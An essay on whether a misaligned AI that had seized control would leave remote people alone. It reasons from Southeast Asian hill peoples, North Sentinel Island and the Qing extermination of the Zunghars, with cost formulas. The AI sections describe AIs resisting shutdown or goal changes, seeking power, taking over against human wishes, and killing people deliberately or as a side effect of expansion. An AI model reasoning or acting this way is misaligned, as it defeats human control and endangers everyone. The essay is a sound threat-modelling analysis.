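# Would a misaligned AI leave people alone because they are not worth the cost?

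## Why states left some peoples alone, and what changes with an AI

For most of recorded history, states governed only part of the land around them. Peoples of the hills, forests, marshes and islands often paid no regular tax and sent no conscripts, even when they lived a few days' walk from a royal capital. The usual explanation is that ruling them would have cost more than it brought in. The same reasoning offers some comfort about artificial intelligence (AI). If an AI far more capable than people, with aims of its own, gained control of the world, it might still not bother with a few thousand remote villagers.

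Whether that comfort is justified depends on what kept states out, and on how much of that would still apply to an AI that could find people easily and always had a use for more land and energy. The AI might also attack because surviving people could build a second AI to contest its power, a motive that has little to do with land. The economics are easiest to see in the human case.

### Hill refuges in Southeast Asia

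The best-known account of peoples beyond the reach of states is *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) by James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale. It is about "Zomia", a name the Dutch scholar Willem van Schendel coined for the uplands between Vietnam and north-eastern India. Scott uses the name for nearly all the land in that belt above about 300 metres, some 2.5 million square kilometres with about a hundred million people from minority groups. He argues that many of their ancestors fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, conscription, forced labour and slavery, and that the kingdoms could rarely follow them at a profit.

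States left some peoples alone partly because it was hard to supply soldiers and tax collectors far from the centre. Before railways, somebody had to carry their food. A person walks about 24 kilometres a day on flat, dry ground, and a strong porter with a 36-kilogram load can go nearly as far. An ox cart carries seven to ten times as much, but it needs a broad track, and on a long journey the animals' fodder uses up part of the load. Scott concludes from figures like these that a land-based kingdom had little control over anything more than 300 kilometres from its centre, even with level ground and good roads.

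Hills cut that distance sharply. In January 1892, in the dry season, a British lieutenant named C. Ainslie led a hundred military policemen and a mule train through the Shan states of eastern Burma. He averaged barely 13 kilometres a day and reported that nobody could use the route in the rains. Scott estimates that a small state centred on one Shan town, Mung Yang, would control less than a third of the area it could have held on a plain. The monsoon also closed the roads from roughly May to October. Scott suggests that a kingdom's true extent in those months was between a quarter and an eighth of its dry-season size. A king could send an expedition to burn houses and crops, but a garrison that stayed into the rains faced starvation or retreat.

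The other reason is that there was so little to collect. The valley kingdoms lived on irrigated rice, which grows above ground in permanent fields and ripens at about the same time. An official can look at the standing crop, estimate the harvest and come back in time to take it. Most hill farmers practised shifting cultivation, in which they cleared a patch of forest, cropped it and later opened another, often with sixty or more kinds of plant growing together. Roots such as cassava can stay in the ground for up to two years after they ripen, and soldiers who want them have to dig them up one at a time. Scott calls raising revenue from such scattered, varied farming "singularly unrewarding". He distinguishes what a kingdom produced from what its ruler could collect, and hill people might live quite well while adding almost nothing to the second.

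The hill peoples of Southeast Asia were mostly free of governors and tax rolls, but they were not safe. Rulers in the region were short of people, since it had about 5.5 inhabitants per square kilometre in 1600, against roughly 35 in India and China. They fought wars largely for captives, whom they marched home by the tens of thousands to plant rice, and slave raiders went up into the hills as well. A raid took much less effort than an occupation, because raiders could go in during the dry season and leave before the rains, and their captives could walk down the mountain.

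Rulers saw the hills as a threat as well as a source of income. Scott describes how people from ungoverned country raided farming settlements, and how a force like the Mongols occasionally overran an entire state. He thinks the more lasting danger was that subjects tired of taxes and conscription could see another way of living and leave to join it.

States largely stopped leaving hill peoples alone in the twentieth century. Scott warns that his analysis makes little sense after 1945, because railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters had made the hills much easier to enter. Governments had also come to want the timber and minerals there, and regimes of every political persuasion moved in. This matters for extending the argument to AI, because the hill peoples were protected only while the hills were hard enough to enter and states had little enough use for what was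 there.

Historians have criticised Scott's book heavily. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a post on the blog Understanding Society, summarises the deepest objection, which comes from Victor Lieberman, a leading historian of the region. Lieberman finds little documentary evidence that large numbers of people ever fled from the lowlands to the hills, except perhaps in central Vietnam. He also points to Borneo, where highlanders practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages although no predatory lowland kingdom was pressing on them. Scott interprets these traits as defences against the state, but if people also have them where there is no state to escape, they are weak evidence of escape.

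That is a serious problem for Scott's account of where hill societies came from, but much less of one for his explanation of why states stayed out, which is the part that matters for AI. A farmer with sixty crops on a remote slope is hard to tax whether or not his great-grandparents fled a king. In a related criticism, the historian Mandy Sadan's review of the book (2010) says it is quite possible that many upland peoples cared very little about the state for much of their history. They could have been outside its control without planning to be.

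One of Lieberman's smaller criticisms does bear on cost. He observes in a footnote to *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010) that Burmese capitals of the Kon-baung period drew major rice levies from Lower Burma, 700 kilometres away, more than twice Scott's limit. But Lower Burma lies down the Irrawaddy river, and Scott stresses how cheap water transport was (by one estimate for thirteenth-century Europe, shipping by sea cost 5 per cent as much as by land). The levies probably count against any fixed radius, but they don't suggest that the hills were cheap to hold.

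### The ruler's sum

A simple formula captures most of Scott's argument, though he doesn't state it as one. The letters below are only for convenience and don't come from any of the historians.

Let V, the resource value, stand for what a group of people, or the land, matter and energy they use, is worth to the stronger party. Let S, the security value, stand for what the stronger party gains by removing a possible threat, whatever the land is worth. And let C, the cost of reach, stand for what it costs to find, get to and control or harm one more group of people. A state moves in when

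V + S > C.

If a ruler cares only about revenue, S is zero and he stops expanding where a place would yield less than it costs to reach and hold. In Scott's account, most of the hills lay beyond this cost-benefit margin.

A hypothetical valley with 5,000 inhabitants would pay 10,000 coins a year in tax, at two coins a head. A garrison there, including the mules and porters needed to feed it, would cost 30,000 coins a year. Annexing the valley would therefore lose a king 20,000 coins a year, and the valley threatens nobody, so he stays out.

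Now suppose a new railway cuts the yearly cost of holding the valley to 500 coins. The villagers are no richer and have done nothing to provoke the king, but he would now clear 9,500 coins a year, so he moves in. At that cost, he would also have reason to tax a hamlet of 300 people.

Without the railway, the cost is again 30,000. But a rebel prince has now taken shelter in the valley, and the king would pay 25,000 coins a year to be rid of the danger. V and S together come to 35,000, so he enters, although the tax covers only a third of the cost. He would enter for any S above 20,000.

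The example shows that being poor and remote gives a people only narrow protection. It helps against a tax collector while travel is expensive, but it may not help at all against a ruler who is afraid. The danger does not have to be real, because the king acts on his own estimate of it, and a false rumour about a rebel prince would have the same effect as a true one.

States have sometimes spent enormous sums to hold difficult terrain. Scott mentions the Chinese army's conquest of Tibet in 1951, when its advance force in Lhasa was close to starving within six months. Rice had to go by ship to Calcutta and then over the mountains by mule. More food came from Inner Mongolia with 26,000 camels, over half of which died or were injured on the way. Whatever the government in Beijing expected to gain from Tibet, it accepted an expense that tax revenue alone would not have justified.

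### Out of reach, not worth reaching, or spared

A weak people can survive next to a much stronger power for three reasons. The power may be unable to reach them. It may be able to, but find that they aren't worth the trouble. Or it may be able to reach them and would gain from doing so, but someone chooses to spare them.

Being out of reach and not being worth the trip can look the same from a distance. In August, a hill village was out of reach because the tracks were under water and there was malaria in the jungle below. An army could have got there in January, but usually had no reason to go. The two situations differ only in the size of the cost, C, so easier travel can end both kinds of safety at once, as it did after 1945.

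Sparing depends on care, or K, which is how much the stronger party would give up to keep the people alive, for any reason, including payment by others. It does not depend on C. The reason can be practical rather than sentimental. According to Scott, wars in precolonial Southeast Asia were not especially bloody, because it made no sense for attackers to kill the people they had gone to war to capture.

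Living subjects supplied the old kingdoms with rice, taxes and soldiers, so a king had the same reason to keep people alive as he had to reach them. Scott quotes a Burmese chronicle: "A soil without people is but a wilderness." Villagers who came under such a state's control lost their freedom, often in terrible ways, but their new master had some interest in their survival.

An AI whose machines could do every job better than a person would have no such interest. It might value the valley for its ground, water and sunlight, but the villagers would contribute nothing to V. Being reached by the AI would therefore be much worse for them than being reached by the kings.

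### What an AI changes

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its makers and other people intended. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a very similar definition from the International AI Safety Report of 2026. Misalignment can be trivial, as in the example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, whatever its aims.

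In an AI takeover, a misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses the term in nearly this way, but excludes cases where AIs get their power through deals with humans that they largely honour. Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and some consider it implausible. The question of whether an AI would leave anyone alone arises only if a takeover has already happened.

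Many researchers expect an AI with almost any aim to seek resources and its own safety. This follows from what Bostrom (2012) called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones because those are useful for nearly everything. More computers and electricity would help an AI prove theorems or make paperclips. Somebody could stop it from doing either by switching it off or rewriting its goals, so it has a reason to prevent that. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the thesis, modelling an agent that has randomly drawn goals and makes a sequence of choices. He finds "an element of truth" in it. He also proves that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the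 agent wants, which limits how much the thesis can predict. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would include an AI in a position to take over the world.

Thorstad isn't persuaded that this leads to catastrophe. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful but be unwilling to ruin humanity to get it. In the terms used above, he thinks K could be large. This is a good reply to the argument that an AI would kill everyone simply because resources are useful, but it mainly concerns whether a takeover would happen at all. It has less force after a takeover, because by then the AI has overridden human wishes on the largest possible scale. K could still be above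 zero, though, because an AI willing to take power from people might mildly prefer that they go on living.

Even a mild preference for keeping people alive could matter, because an AI takeover may reverse what happens by default. A king needed a reason to send soldiers into a valley. If he decided against annexing it, he did nothing and the villagers stayed alive. After an AI takeover, people might die unless the AI had a reason to keep them alive.

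Greenblatt expects the opposite from an AI engaged in industrial expansion, meaning the rapid growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers, on Earth and then in space. If AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of that growth, which might boil the oceans or take the living world apart for energy and materials. The steep hills and bad roads that stop soldiers from reaching a valley would not protect its people from a change in air temperature.

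So the villagers would survive only if the AI did something on their account, such as building more slowly, keeping its industry out of a region, or putting people in a shelter. That has a price. Let P, the cost of sparing, be what the stronger party gives up in resources, time or guarding by leaving people alive. Under industrial expansion, people live only if

K > P.

Suppose an AI is building power plants downstream of the invented valley, and their waste heat will make the valley unliveable within ten years. Moving the plants would cost the equivalent of 400 coins. An AI willing to give up as much as 500 coins for the villagers' lives would move them. An AI willing to give up only 300 would leave the plants where they are, and the villagers would die even though it would prefer that they lived. An AI with no preference would never consider moving the plants.

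An AI might still send machines after people on purpose. The king's rule would apply to that decision, so V and S would have to exceed C. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, has argued that surviving humans could build a rival AI, which implies that S would be high. V and S are also parts of P, because an AI that leaves a valley alone gives up the land and energy there and has to either watch the inhabitants or accept the risk they pose.

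P contains nothing like C. In the original example, taking the villagers would have cost the king 20,000 coins more than they were worth to him. That gap protected them whether or not he liked them, and they had done nothing to earn it. Without it, even a very small V counts against them unless K is larger, so it matters whether an AI would ever have enough resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has approached this question with a calculation about sunlight.

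Disease is a partial precedent for people dying without anyone deciding to pursue them. Scott reports that diseases brought by Europeans killed as many as 90 per cent of the inhabitants in many parts of the Americas. The Siriono of eastern Bolivia were village farmers until about 1920, when influenza and smallpox killed many of them. The survivors, who were also under attack and at risk of enslavement, gave up their crops and foraged in small bands. Infection spread beyond the reach of government, so it could kill the Siriono without any official first deciding whether they were worth ruling. But the survivors could scatter into the forest, away from the settlements where people fell ill. If an AI's industry kept growing until it covered the Earth, people would have no comparable refuge.

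All of this assumes that the AI expands quickly. Greenblatt allows that some AIs might not want to, or might dislike change for its own sake, but he doesn't think this helps much. If several AIs shared power and even some of them wanted fast growth, it would happen unless the others made a deal with them or fought them, and people could die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs were doing. He puts more weight on the size of P. He argues that keeping people alive would take very few of an AI's resources compared with everything it could eventually gain in space, so a slight K might be enough.

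## North Sentinel Island: a people within easy reach who are left alone

The Sentinelese are a small group who live on North Sentinel, a forested island in the Bay of Bengal that is part of India's Andaman Islands. India could occupy the island whenever it liked, but it leaves them alone because it cares a little about them and gives up very little by staying away. The Sentinelese gather food and hunt and fish with bows and spears. They have driven off or killed many of the strangers who landed.

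The island is about the size of Manhattan (Wallace 2018, National Geographic), or roughly 60 square kilometres. It lies some 36 kilometres from the nearest village on South Andaman and about 50 from Port Blair, the territory's capital, where the Indian navy and coast guard keep ships. The island has no natural harbour, and in rough weather the surrounding reef can keep boats off for days. Even so, these distances are far shorter than the roughly 300 kilometres at which Scott's kingdoms lost control.

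Nobody knows how many people live there, because Indian officials count whoever they can see from a boat or a helicopter. The 2001 census found 39, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Safety and population profile of the primitive tribes* (2005), and the 2011 census found 15. The drop probably reflects who was on the beach more than it reflects deaths. Most estimates lie between 50 and 200, and the highest is 500. The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025) reported that an official said in September 2025 that the government might try a "non-invasive thermal census", which would presumably mean counting people by their body heat without landing.

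### From neglect to restraint

The British mostly ignored the island, but in January 1880 an officer named Maurice Vidal Portman landed with an armed party and carried off six people, an elderly couple and four children. All of them fell ill in Port Blair. The couple died, and Portman sent the children home with presents. He also noted that the soil would suit coconuts, and suggested that if the government ever wanted a plantation there, it should capture the islanders and hold them in a camp until they were used to outsiders. The government never did this, and for decades officials made only brief visits. In 1951 the census of newly independent India either left the Sentinelese out or reused an estimate from 1913.

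Legal protection came five years later. The *Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*, published in the Andaman and Nicobar Gazette that June, lists the Sentinelese among the tribes it covers. Anyone who entered a closed reserve without a pass risked up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. In April 1957 the islands' chief commissioner made North Sentinel a reserve, but the reserve extended only to the coastline.

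The regulation barred private visitors but not the government, which sent expeditions to befriend the islanders for three decades. The anthropologist T. N. Pandit led the first in 1967 and found empty huts with fires still burning. In 1974 an islander shot the director of a documentary in the thigh. Then in January 1991 some islanders came out unarmed and took coconuts from a party that included Madhumala Chattopadhyay, whom Zakeer (2018) profiled in *Meet the first woman to contact one of the world’s most isolated tribes*. The islanders didn't stay friendly, and later parties often couldn't get close. Officials also grew worried about epidemics and about whether they should be making contact at all. M. Sasikumar of the Anthropological Survey of India told The Hindu that the government abandoned contact expeditions after 1996, although officials still made occasional visits to check on the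 islanders or leave gifts.

The tsunami of December 2004 prompted one of those checks. Three days after the earthquake, a government helicopter flew over to look for survivors, and several islanders shot arrows and threw stones at it. By 5 January the Ministry of Home Affairs had reported that the islanders were safe.

The policy faced a harder test in January 2006, when islanders killed two men who had been fishing illegally and whose boat had drifted to the shore. The coast guard sent a helicopter armed with a light machine gun to recover the bodies. The crew were banned from shooting at the Sentinelese, and archers drove them away without the bodies. The authorities prosecuted nobody for the killings.

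In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old American missionary, paid fishermen to take him near the island, and the Sentinelese killed him too. Police arrested seven people for helping him get there and opened a murder case against "unknown individuals", but there was no suggestion that they would charge an islander. Officers looking for the body turned back after seeing armed men on the beach from about 400 metres away, and the authorities eventually gave up the search.

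A few months later, a minister told parliament that the government followed an "eyes-on and hands-off" practice, according to NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019). By then the reserve included five kilometres of sea around the island. He said such belts were meant partly to keep the fish and turtles for the tribes. Coast guard ships and aircraft patrolled the area, along with police boats.

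These patrols do not keep everyone out. On 29 March 2025 Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old American YouTuber, reached the island alone in an inflatable boat, steering by GPS. According to police cited in *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe’s island* (Hauser and Kumar, 2025), he saw no one and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the shore. Police arrested him two days later. He pleaded guilty and got 25 days in prison and a fine of 15,000 rupees, according to *The right not to appear* (González Senosiain, 2026).

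Fishermen come much more often. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, counts illegal fishing among the main threats to them. In March 2026 a police patrol found two men anchored within 200 metres of the beach, who said they would leave after a cup of tea.

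The island has therefore been through both neglect and restraint, which look much alike to the islanders. In 1951 hardly anyone in government was thinking about the Sentinelese, and leaving them alone took no effort. Today India pays for patrols, prosecutes trespassers and accepts the deaths of its own citizens without retaliating. If officials lost interest again, the fishermen would move in.

### What keeps India away

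Expense explains very little of why the islanders are left alone. If a tourist can get there in an inflatable boat, a state with a navy can do so at almost no expense. The American Scholar's *The Last Island of the Savages* recounts how a cargo ship ran aground on the reef in 1981, armed islanders gathered on the beach, and an Indian naval tug and a helicopter got the crew off. Finding people inside the forest is harder, and many search parties have seen only empty huts. But a government that wanted the land could clear the forest without finding everyone first.

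The islanders' arrows don't add much to the military cost either. They work on India mainly because India won't shoot back.

In 1867 the Onge, who live on another of the Andaman Islands, killed eight sailors. The British, who then ruled the islands, sent a punitive expedition that killed seventy Onge, about a tenth of the population, according to Minority Rights Group. In 2006 the Sentinelese had also killed outsiders, and they were no better armed against a machine gun than the Onge had been against rifles. They were left alone because India was unwilling to do what the British had done.

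Fear of spreading disease is a large part of the official case for staying away, and the history of the Onge shows the danger. Friendly relations with them began in 1887, and illness followed. Minority Rights Group gives their numbers as 670 in 1901, 250 in 1930 and about 100 in 2006. But the risk of an epidemic only deters someone who would mind if the islanders died. A government that wanted the island empty would find an epidemic useful. The fear of disease is therefore best counted as part of India's care for the islanders.

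The same goes for law and public opinion. They make care more reliable, because an official who feels nothing for the Sentinelese may still worry about a court case, a question in parliament or bad press. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because the government sent expeditions to the island for thirty years while the 1956 regulation was in force.

People who care about the Sentinelese disagree on what to do. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in official missions between 1986 and 2004, says it may be time to reconnect with them to protect them from encroachment (Arab News, *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*, 2026). Sasikumar wants no intervention.

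That leaves the low value of the land, which seems to matter a great deal. North Sentinel is about one part in 55,000 of India's territory. Its people cannot threaten anyone who stays off their island, so India has no security reason to remove them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the island and its waters could earn 10 million dollars a year, and that guarding them costs another 5 million. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so leaving the Sentinelese alone would cost each of them about one cent a year. Very slight goodwill would be enough to justify that, even if most Indians never thought about the island.

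### When the land is worth more

Much more money is at stake on Great Nicobar, at the other end of the same territory. The island is home to the Shompen, a forest people who numbered 398 in the 2001 census. The 1956 regulation covers them as well, and the chief commissioner put their island on the same list of reserves in 1957. The government is nonetheless backing a development there that would cost 720 billion rupees, about 500 rupees for every person in India. *Empower the guardians of the earth, do not rob them*, an article opposing the project, estimates that it would destroy 800,000 to a million trees. Shompen who spoke to an official committee said they wanted to keep living undisturbed in their forest.

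The Shompen and the Sentinelese live under the same government and the same regulation, but the Shompen, whose island has attracted a huge investment, are getting much less protection. From the start, the regulation let the chief commissioner give unoccupied land in a reserve to outsiders if he thought this was in the public interest. Two islands make a small sample, though, and the project isn't an attack on the Shompen. The Shompen are also less hostile to visitors than the Sentinelese, which may make it easier to build near them.

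In October 2025, Survival International, a London-based group that campaigns for Indigenous rights, counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples worldwide, meaning groups that avoid sustained contact with outsiders. Most live in the South American countries that share the Amazon. Logging, mining, oil and gas drilling and other extractive industries threaten about nine in ten of the groups, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years* reports that nearly 65 per cent face logging, about 40 per cent mining and around 20 per cent agribusiness, with many facing more than one of these threats.

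These figures come from campaigners, and a threatened group may survive for a long time. The forecast that half could be gone within ten years assumes that governments don't do more to protect them. Still, the count suggests that North Sentinel is unusual. Most uncontacted peoples live on land that somebody wants for its timber, minerals or soil, so protecting them conflicts with making money. Many have probably lasted this long because their forests were hard to enter, as the hills of Southeast Asia once were, but roads are now making them easier to enter. Survival International also argues that protection works. Popular Science's *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036* quotes it as writing of uncontacted peoples, "When their rights are respected, they thrive and survive."

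Isolated people can come under pressure even when nobody is pursuing them. In November 2026, about twenty members of an isolated Awá group in north-eastern Brazil walked up to a government post and asked for yams, which they carried back into the forest. In *Uncontacted People Walked Out of the Amazon to Ask for Food*, Rabie (2026) connects their appearance with illegal logging, land grabbing and the spread of farms into the forest where they hunt and gather. The loggers wanted trees, and the Awá had less to eat. An AI's industrial expansion could kill people in much the same way, as a by-product.

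### How far the comparison carries over to an AI

North Sentinel is good evidence that a weak people can live for decades beside a far stronger power that cares about them only a little. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that could spare people with as little sacrifice.

The island is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would have that preference. India's restraint comes from people with human morals, who can imagine armed strangers landing on their beach or their children dying of a stranger's illness. Those who can't imagine this still have to answer to voters and judges. A misaligned AI might have no such feelings, and after a takeover nobody would have the power to prosecute or embarrass it. It would know what happened to the Onge as well as any anthropologist does, but knowing that contact kills people doesn't make anyone want to prevent it. We have to reason from how AIs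 are made to judge whether one would care even slightly, and Greenblatt has tried to quantify this.

To keep the Sentinelese alive, an AI might also have to limit its industry far beyond the island. India can build ports and power stations everywhere else and the Sentinelese will still have fish and breathable air. An AI whose industry was heating the whole planet could keep every machine outside the same five-kilometre circle around North Sentinel and still kill everyone on the island.

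## The Qing destruction of the Zunghars: a rival removed from poor land

The Zunghars, a Mongol people of Central Asia, lived on land that would bring an empire little revenue, but unlike the Sentinelese, whom India has no reason to fear, they could raise armies and compete for allies. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty, the Manchu rulers of China from 1644 to 1912, spent heavily to conquer the Zunghars and then set out to kill them. Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005), a leading history of the conquest, concludes that the Zunghars disappeared "as a state and as a people".

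The Zunghars were western Mongol (Oirat) tribes who united in the early seventeenth century near today's border between China and Kazakhstan. Most were herders, but Pilkington's encyclopedia entry *Zunghars* also describes farms, crafts, monasteries and a script of their own. By 1700 they also ruled the oasis towns of what is now Xinjiang. In 1688 they invaded Outer Mongolia, and the Khalkha Mongols who lived there turned to the Qing for protection. The Zunghars occupied Tibet in 1717 and beat a Qing army in 1731.

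### Why the steppe had been too expensive

The Ili valley, in the Zunghar heartland, is almost 3,000 kilometres from Beijing, about ten times the distance at which the kingdoms Scott describes lost control. An army going there had to cross deserts and bring its own grain, and it needed more horses to carry supplies than to fight. When the food ran low, it had to turn back. The herders could move their wealth out of the army's way and return once it had left.

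There was also very little to tax. The Qianlong emperor (r. 1736–1795) later mocked the "mediocre folk" who had thought the Zunghars a people "whose land is uncultivable and whose people are unruly". According to Li (2018), in *The Formation of the Qing State in Global Perspective*, he counted his own grandfather, the Kangxi emperor, among the "mediocre folk". Kangxi had personally led armies against the Zunghars in 1696 and 1697 and driven them back from the Gobi Desert, but he did not try to hold their homeland.

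Historians disagree about what made the conquest possible. Perdue stresses supply. By the 1750s, trade had grown enough for officials to buy large amounts of grain in north-western China and send it along a chain of posts into Xinjiang. Even so, the army's purchases roughly tripled grain prices in the border province of Gansu. Li objects that a supply route had existed for decades, with soldiers growing food at Hami and sometimes as far west as Turfan. He thinks the treasury mattered more, because it paid for frontier wars out of its reserves. But by his own figures, reserves were only 30 to 40 million taels (a tael was about 37 grams of silver) for most of the period from 1734 to 1761, compared with 62 million in 1730. Better supply and a solvent treasury made the war possible, but a Zunghar civil war explains much better why it began in 1755.

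Agreements with Russia also helped the Qing. The previous dynasty, the Ming, could never close off the Mongols' escape routes into the steppe, according to a history reposted by the website Weapons and Warfare. The Qing and Russia signed frontier treaties in 1689 and 1727 that divided much of Inner Asia between them and left the nomads less room to retreat. In 1690 the Zunghar ruler Galdan proposed a military alliance to Russia, according to Kuznetsova (2021), in *The Sacral Nature of Power in the Qing Empire*, but no Russian army came to help him. The border was never sealed, though, and many Zunghars later escaped across it.

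### Conquest, revolt and extermination

The civil war followed the death of the ruler Galdan Tseren in 1745. Amursana, a nobleman who had lost the struggle for power, fled to the Qing in 1754 and offered to help them. The next spring Qianlong sent at least 50,000 soldiers, who handed out leaflets promising rewards and protection to anyone who complied. The soldiers met hardly any resistance and captured Dawaachi, Amursana's strongest rival. The army withdrew that summer.

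Qianlong meant to divide the country into four and let Amursana rule one part. He was not yet trying to exterminate anyone. But Amursana wanted to rule the whole country. While escorting the captive Dawaachi, he attacked Qing border troops, escaped and began a revolt.

The emperor then ordered his commanders to "show no mercy at all to these rebels" and to spare only the old and weak. He reasoned that earlier campaigns had been too lenient, and that if the army behaved as before, it would withdraw and the trouble would start again. His edicts were inconsistent. One condemned all the followers of any leader who refused to come and beg to surrender. A later one called for the death of every able-bodied man and gave the surviving women to the troops as slaves. Pilkington argues that commanders found it safer to kill too many people than too few, because Qianlong rewarded those who carried out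 massacres and punished those who only took territory. Russian officials in Siberia reported that Manchu troops were killing men, women and children.

Amursana came back while the Qing were dealing with a revolt among the Khalkhas, but he never raised more than 10,000 men. In the summer of 1757 he fled again, with 50,000 Qing soldiers pursuing him, and reached Russia, where he died of smallpox in September.

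Qing patrols kept hunting Zunghars in the mountains until 1762. The soldiers weren't there to collect anything, and their officers' reports show how much effort the army would put into finding a few people who had nothing to tax. In 1757 a hundred soldiers searched the banks of the Manas River and killed several small groups, including children. A wounded prisoner told them that four people had escaped, and they chased the four for two days, until rain washed out the tracks. In 1758 another unit tortured a captive named Barang until he agreed to guide them to the mountains where his friends and family were hiding. After a two-day march the soldiers left their horses below, climbed up at night and killed the men, women and children they found.

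### How many people died

The best-known figures come from Wei Yuan, a Chinese scholar born in 1794 who wrote a history of the Qing's wars. He put the Zunghars at 200,000 households, or about 600,000 people. By his account, 40 per cent died of smallpox (about 240,000 people), 20 per cent fled to Russia or the Kazakhs (about 120,000), and Qing soldiers killed 30 per cent (about 180,000). The remaining tenth presumably includes those who surrendered.

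Wei Yuan was writing generations later, and his shares are suspiciously round. Pilkington compares three modern estimates. Perdue keeps 30 per cent killed and 40 per cent dead of smallpox. Owen Lattimore, who also used Chinese sources, has 50 per cent killed and 20 per cent dead of smallpox. Both think 30 per cent survived, in exile or slavery. Ilya Zlatkin, working mostly from Russian sources, thinks only 7 per cent survived, but doesn't separate the causes of death. For a population of 600,000, Perdue and Lattimore agree on about 420,000 deaths but differ by 120,000 on how many the soldiers killed.

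Some older accounts say the Qing killed a million. Kuznetsova traces this number to a Chinese book of 1777 and suggests that the characters for "a million" may mean "a great many". She's probably right to distrust the number, since it exceeds the estimated population. She also argues that the Qing wanted to destroy the Zunghar state and not the people. That fits the plan of 1755 well, but it is hard to reconcile with the later edicts or with the punishment of generals who let people escape.

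Not every Zunghar died or left. In *Jungar Refugees and the Making of Empire on Qing China's Kazakh Frontier*, Levey (2014) uses Manchu documents to follow refugees who played a part in the region's history after 1759. In *The Qing Extermination of the Zünghars*, Brophy (2023) also stresses that some survived, and he traces the mass killing to the first campaigns' failure to absorb a society that was already breaking up. On his account, continuing violence, made worse by famine and disease, drove the emperor to order the extermination of those who were hiding or still resisting.

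### Was it security?

Li argues that it was. He calls the Qing's wars against the Zunghars "defensive and preemptive" and treats the gain of Xinjiang as a by-product. The Qing had conquered China with the help of the southern Mongols, who lived close to Beijing, and the dynasty's safety depended on keeping them loyal. The Zunghars were a rival power that other Mongols might turn to. They also competed for influence in Tibet, whose form of Buddhism most Mongols followed. Qianlong's father, the Yongzheng emperor, wrote that as long as the Zunghars survived, the question of Tibet would stay unsettled and all the Mongols would remain undecided.

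The new territory lost money, which supports this reading. Li reports that the government subsidised Xinjiang by as much as a million taels a year in the eighteenth century. According to the publisher's summary of Millward's *Beyond the Pass* (1998), a study of Qing rule there, control depended on sizeable yearly subsidies. Critics objected to the expansion, and the court tried to satisfy them by making the region pay for itself.

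We can use Li's figures to estimate what security might have been worth. The main campaigns against the Zunghars between 1690 and 1734 cost about 10, 50 and 54 million taels, an average of roughly 2.5 million a year. The final conquest, including a campaign against the Muslims of southern Xinjiang, cost 33 million, which was most of a year's revenue. If the earlier wars would have continued at the same average cost, ending them would have saved 2.5 million a year. Subtracting up to 1 million for the subsidy leaves at least 1.5 million a year, enough to repay the conquest within about 22 years. In the ruler's sum, V was too small to cover even the cost of holding the land, but a large S could still justify the war.

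No one at court is known to have made this calculation, and it may make the conquest look more worthwhile than it was. The two sides had reached an accord in 1739, so the wars might not have continued without the conquest. The new frontier also brought new wars, and invasions from the neighbouring state of Kokand cost the Qing another 21 million taels between 1820 and 1831.

In August 1757 the Kazakh ruler Ablai, who feared punishment for having sheltered Amursana, offered all his people's land to the Qing. Qianlong refused it and let the Kazakhs remain tributaries who paid no tax, which suggests he was not hungry for land in general. He did want the Zunghars' old pastures, though. Kuznetsova describes how his patrols drove Kazakh herders off them in the 1760s, and she cites a 1759 edict that welcomed the empty land as a help to farming and mining. So the land was worth something, but probably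 far less than the war cost.

Other motives are harder to rule out. Qianlong asked how he could leave the Zunghars alone outside his civilisation when his country included all the other Mongols. Kuznetsova accepts that they were a real threat, but adds that beating them would help prove the dynasty's right to rule, since the Ming had also suffered Oirat attacks. The emperor was the Son of Heaven, and a ruler who accepted his authority and then defied him committed one of the gravest crimes in Chinese law. Pilkington emphasises that Qianlong was furious at Amursana's betrayal and wanted to terrify anyone else who might rebel.

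Security explains the invasion better than the extermination. By 1755 the Zunghars were weaker than they had been for decades, so it was a good time to remove a future danger with little effort. Killing them after their state had collapsed needs a further explanation. Qianlong's reason was that they had "repeatedly submitted and then rebelled", so he no longer believed a surrender would last. That is still an argument about security, but anger and wounded authority may have made it much easier for him to accept.

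### The Mongols who were spared

The Qing ended other threats on the steppe without exterminating a people. When the Khalkhas joined the empire in 1691, the Qing organised them into the same administrative units as the southern Mongols. Some of them rebelled in 1756, during the Zunghar war. The Qing executed the leader of the revolt and his family but did not exterminate the Khalkhas.

The Torghuts are an even closer comparison, because they were Oirats like the Zunghars. They left the Volga region of Russia and reached northern Xinjiang in 1771. The historian Onuma notes that the Qing accepted their submission and chose pastures for them. By then the Qing had started resettling surviving Oirats in the Ili valley and recovering others from captivity among the Kazakhs and Uyghurs.

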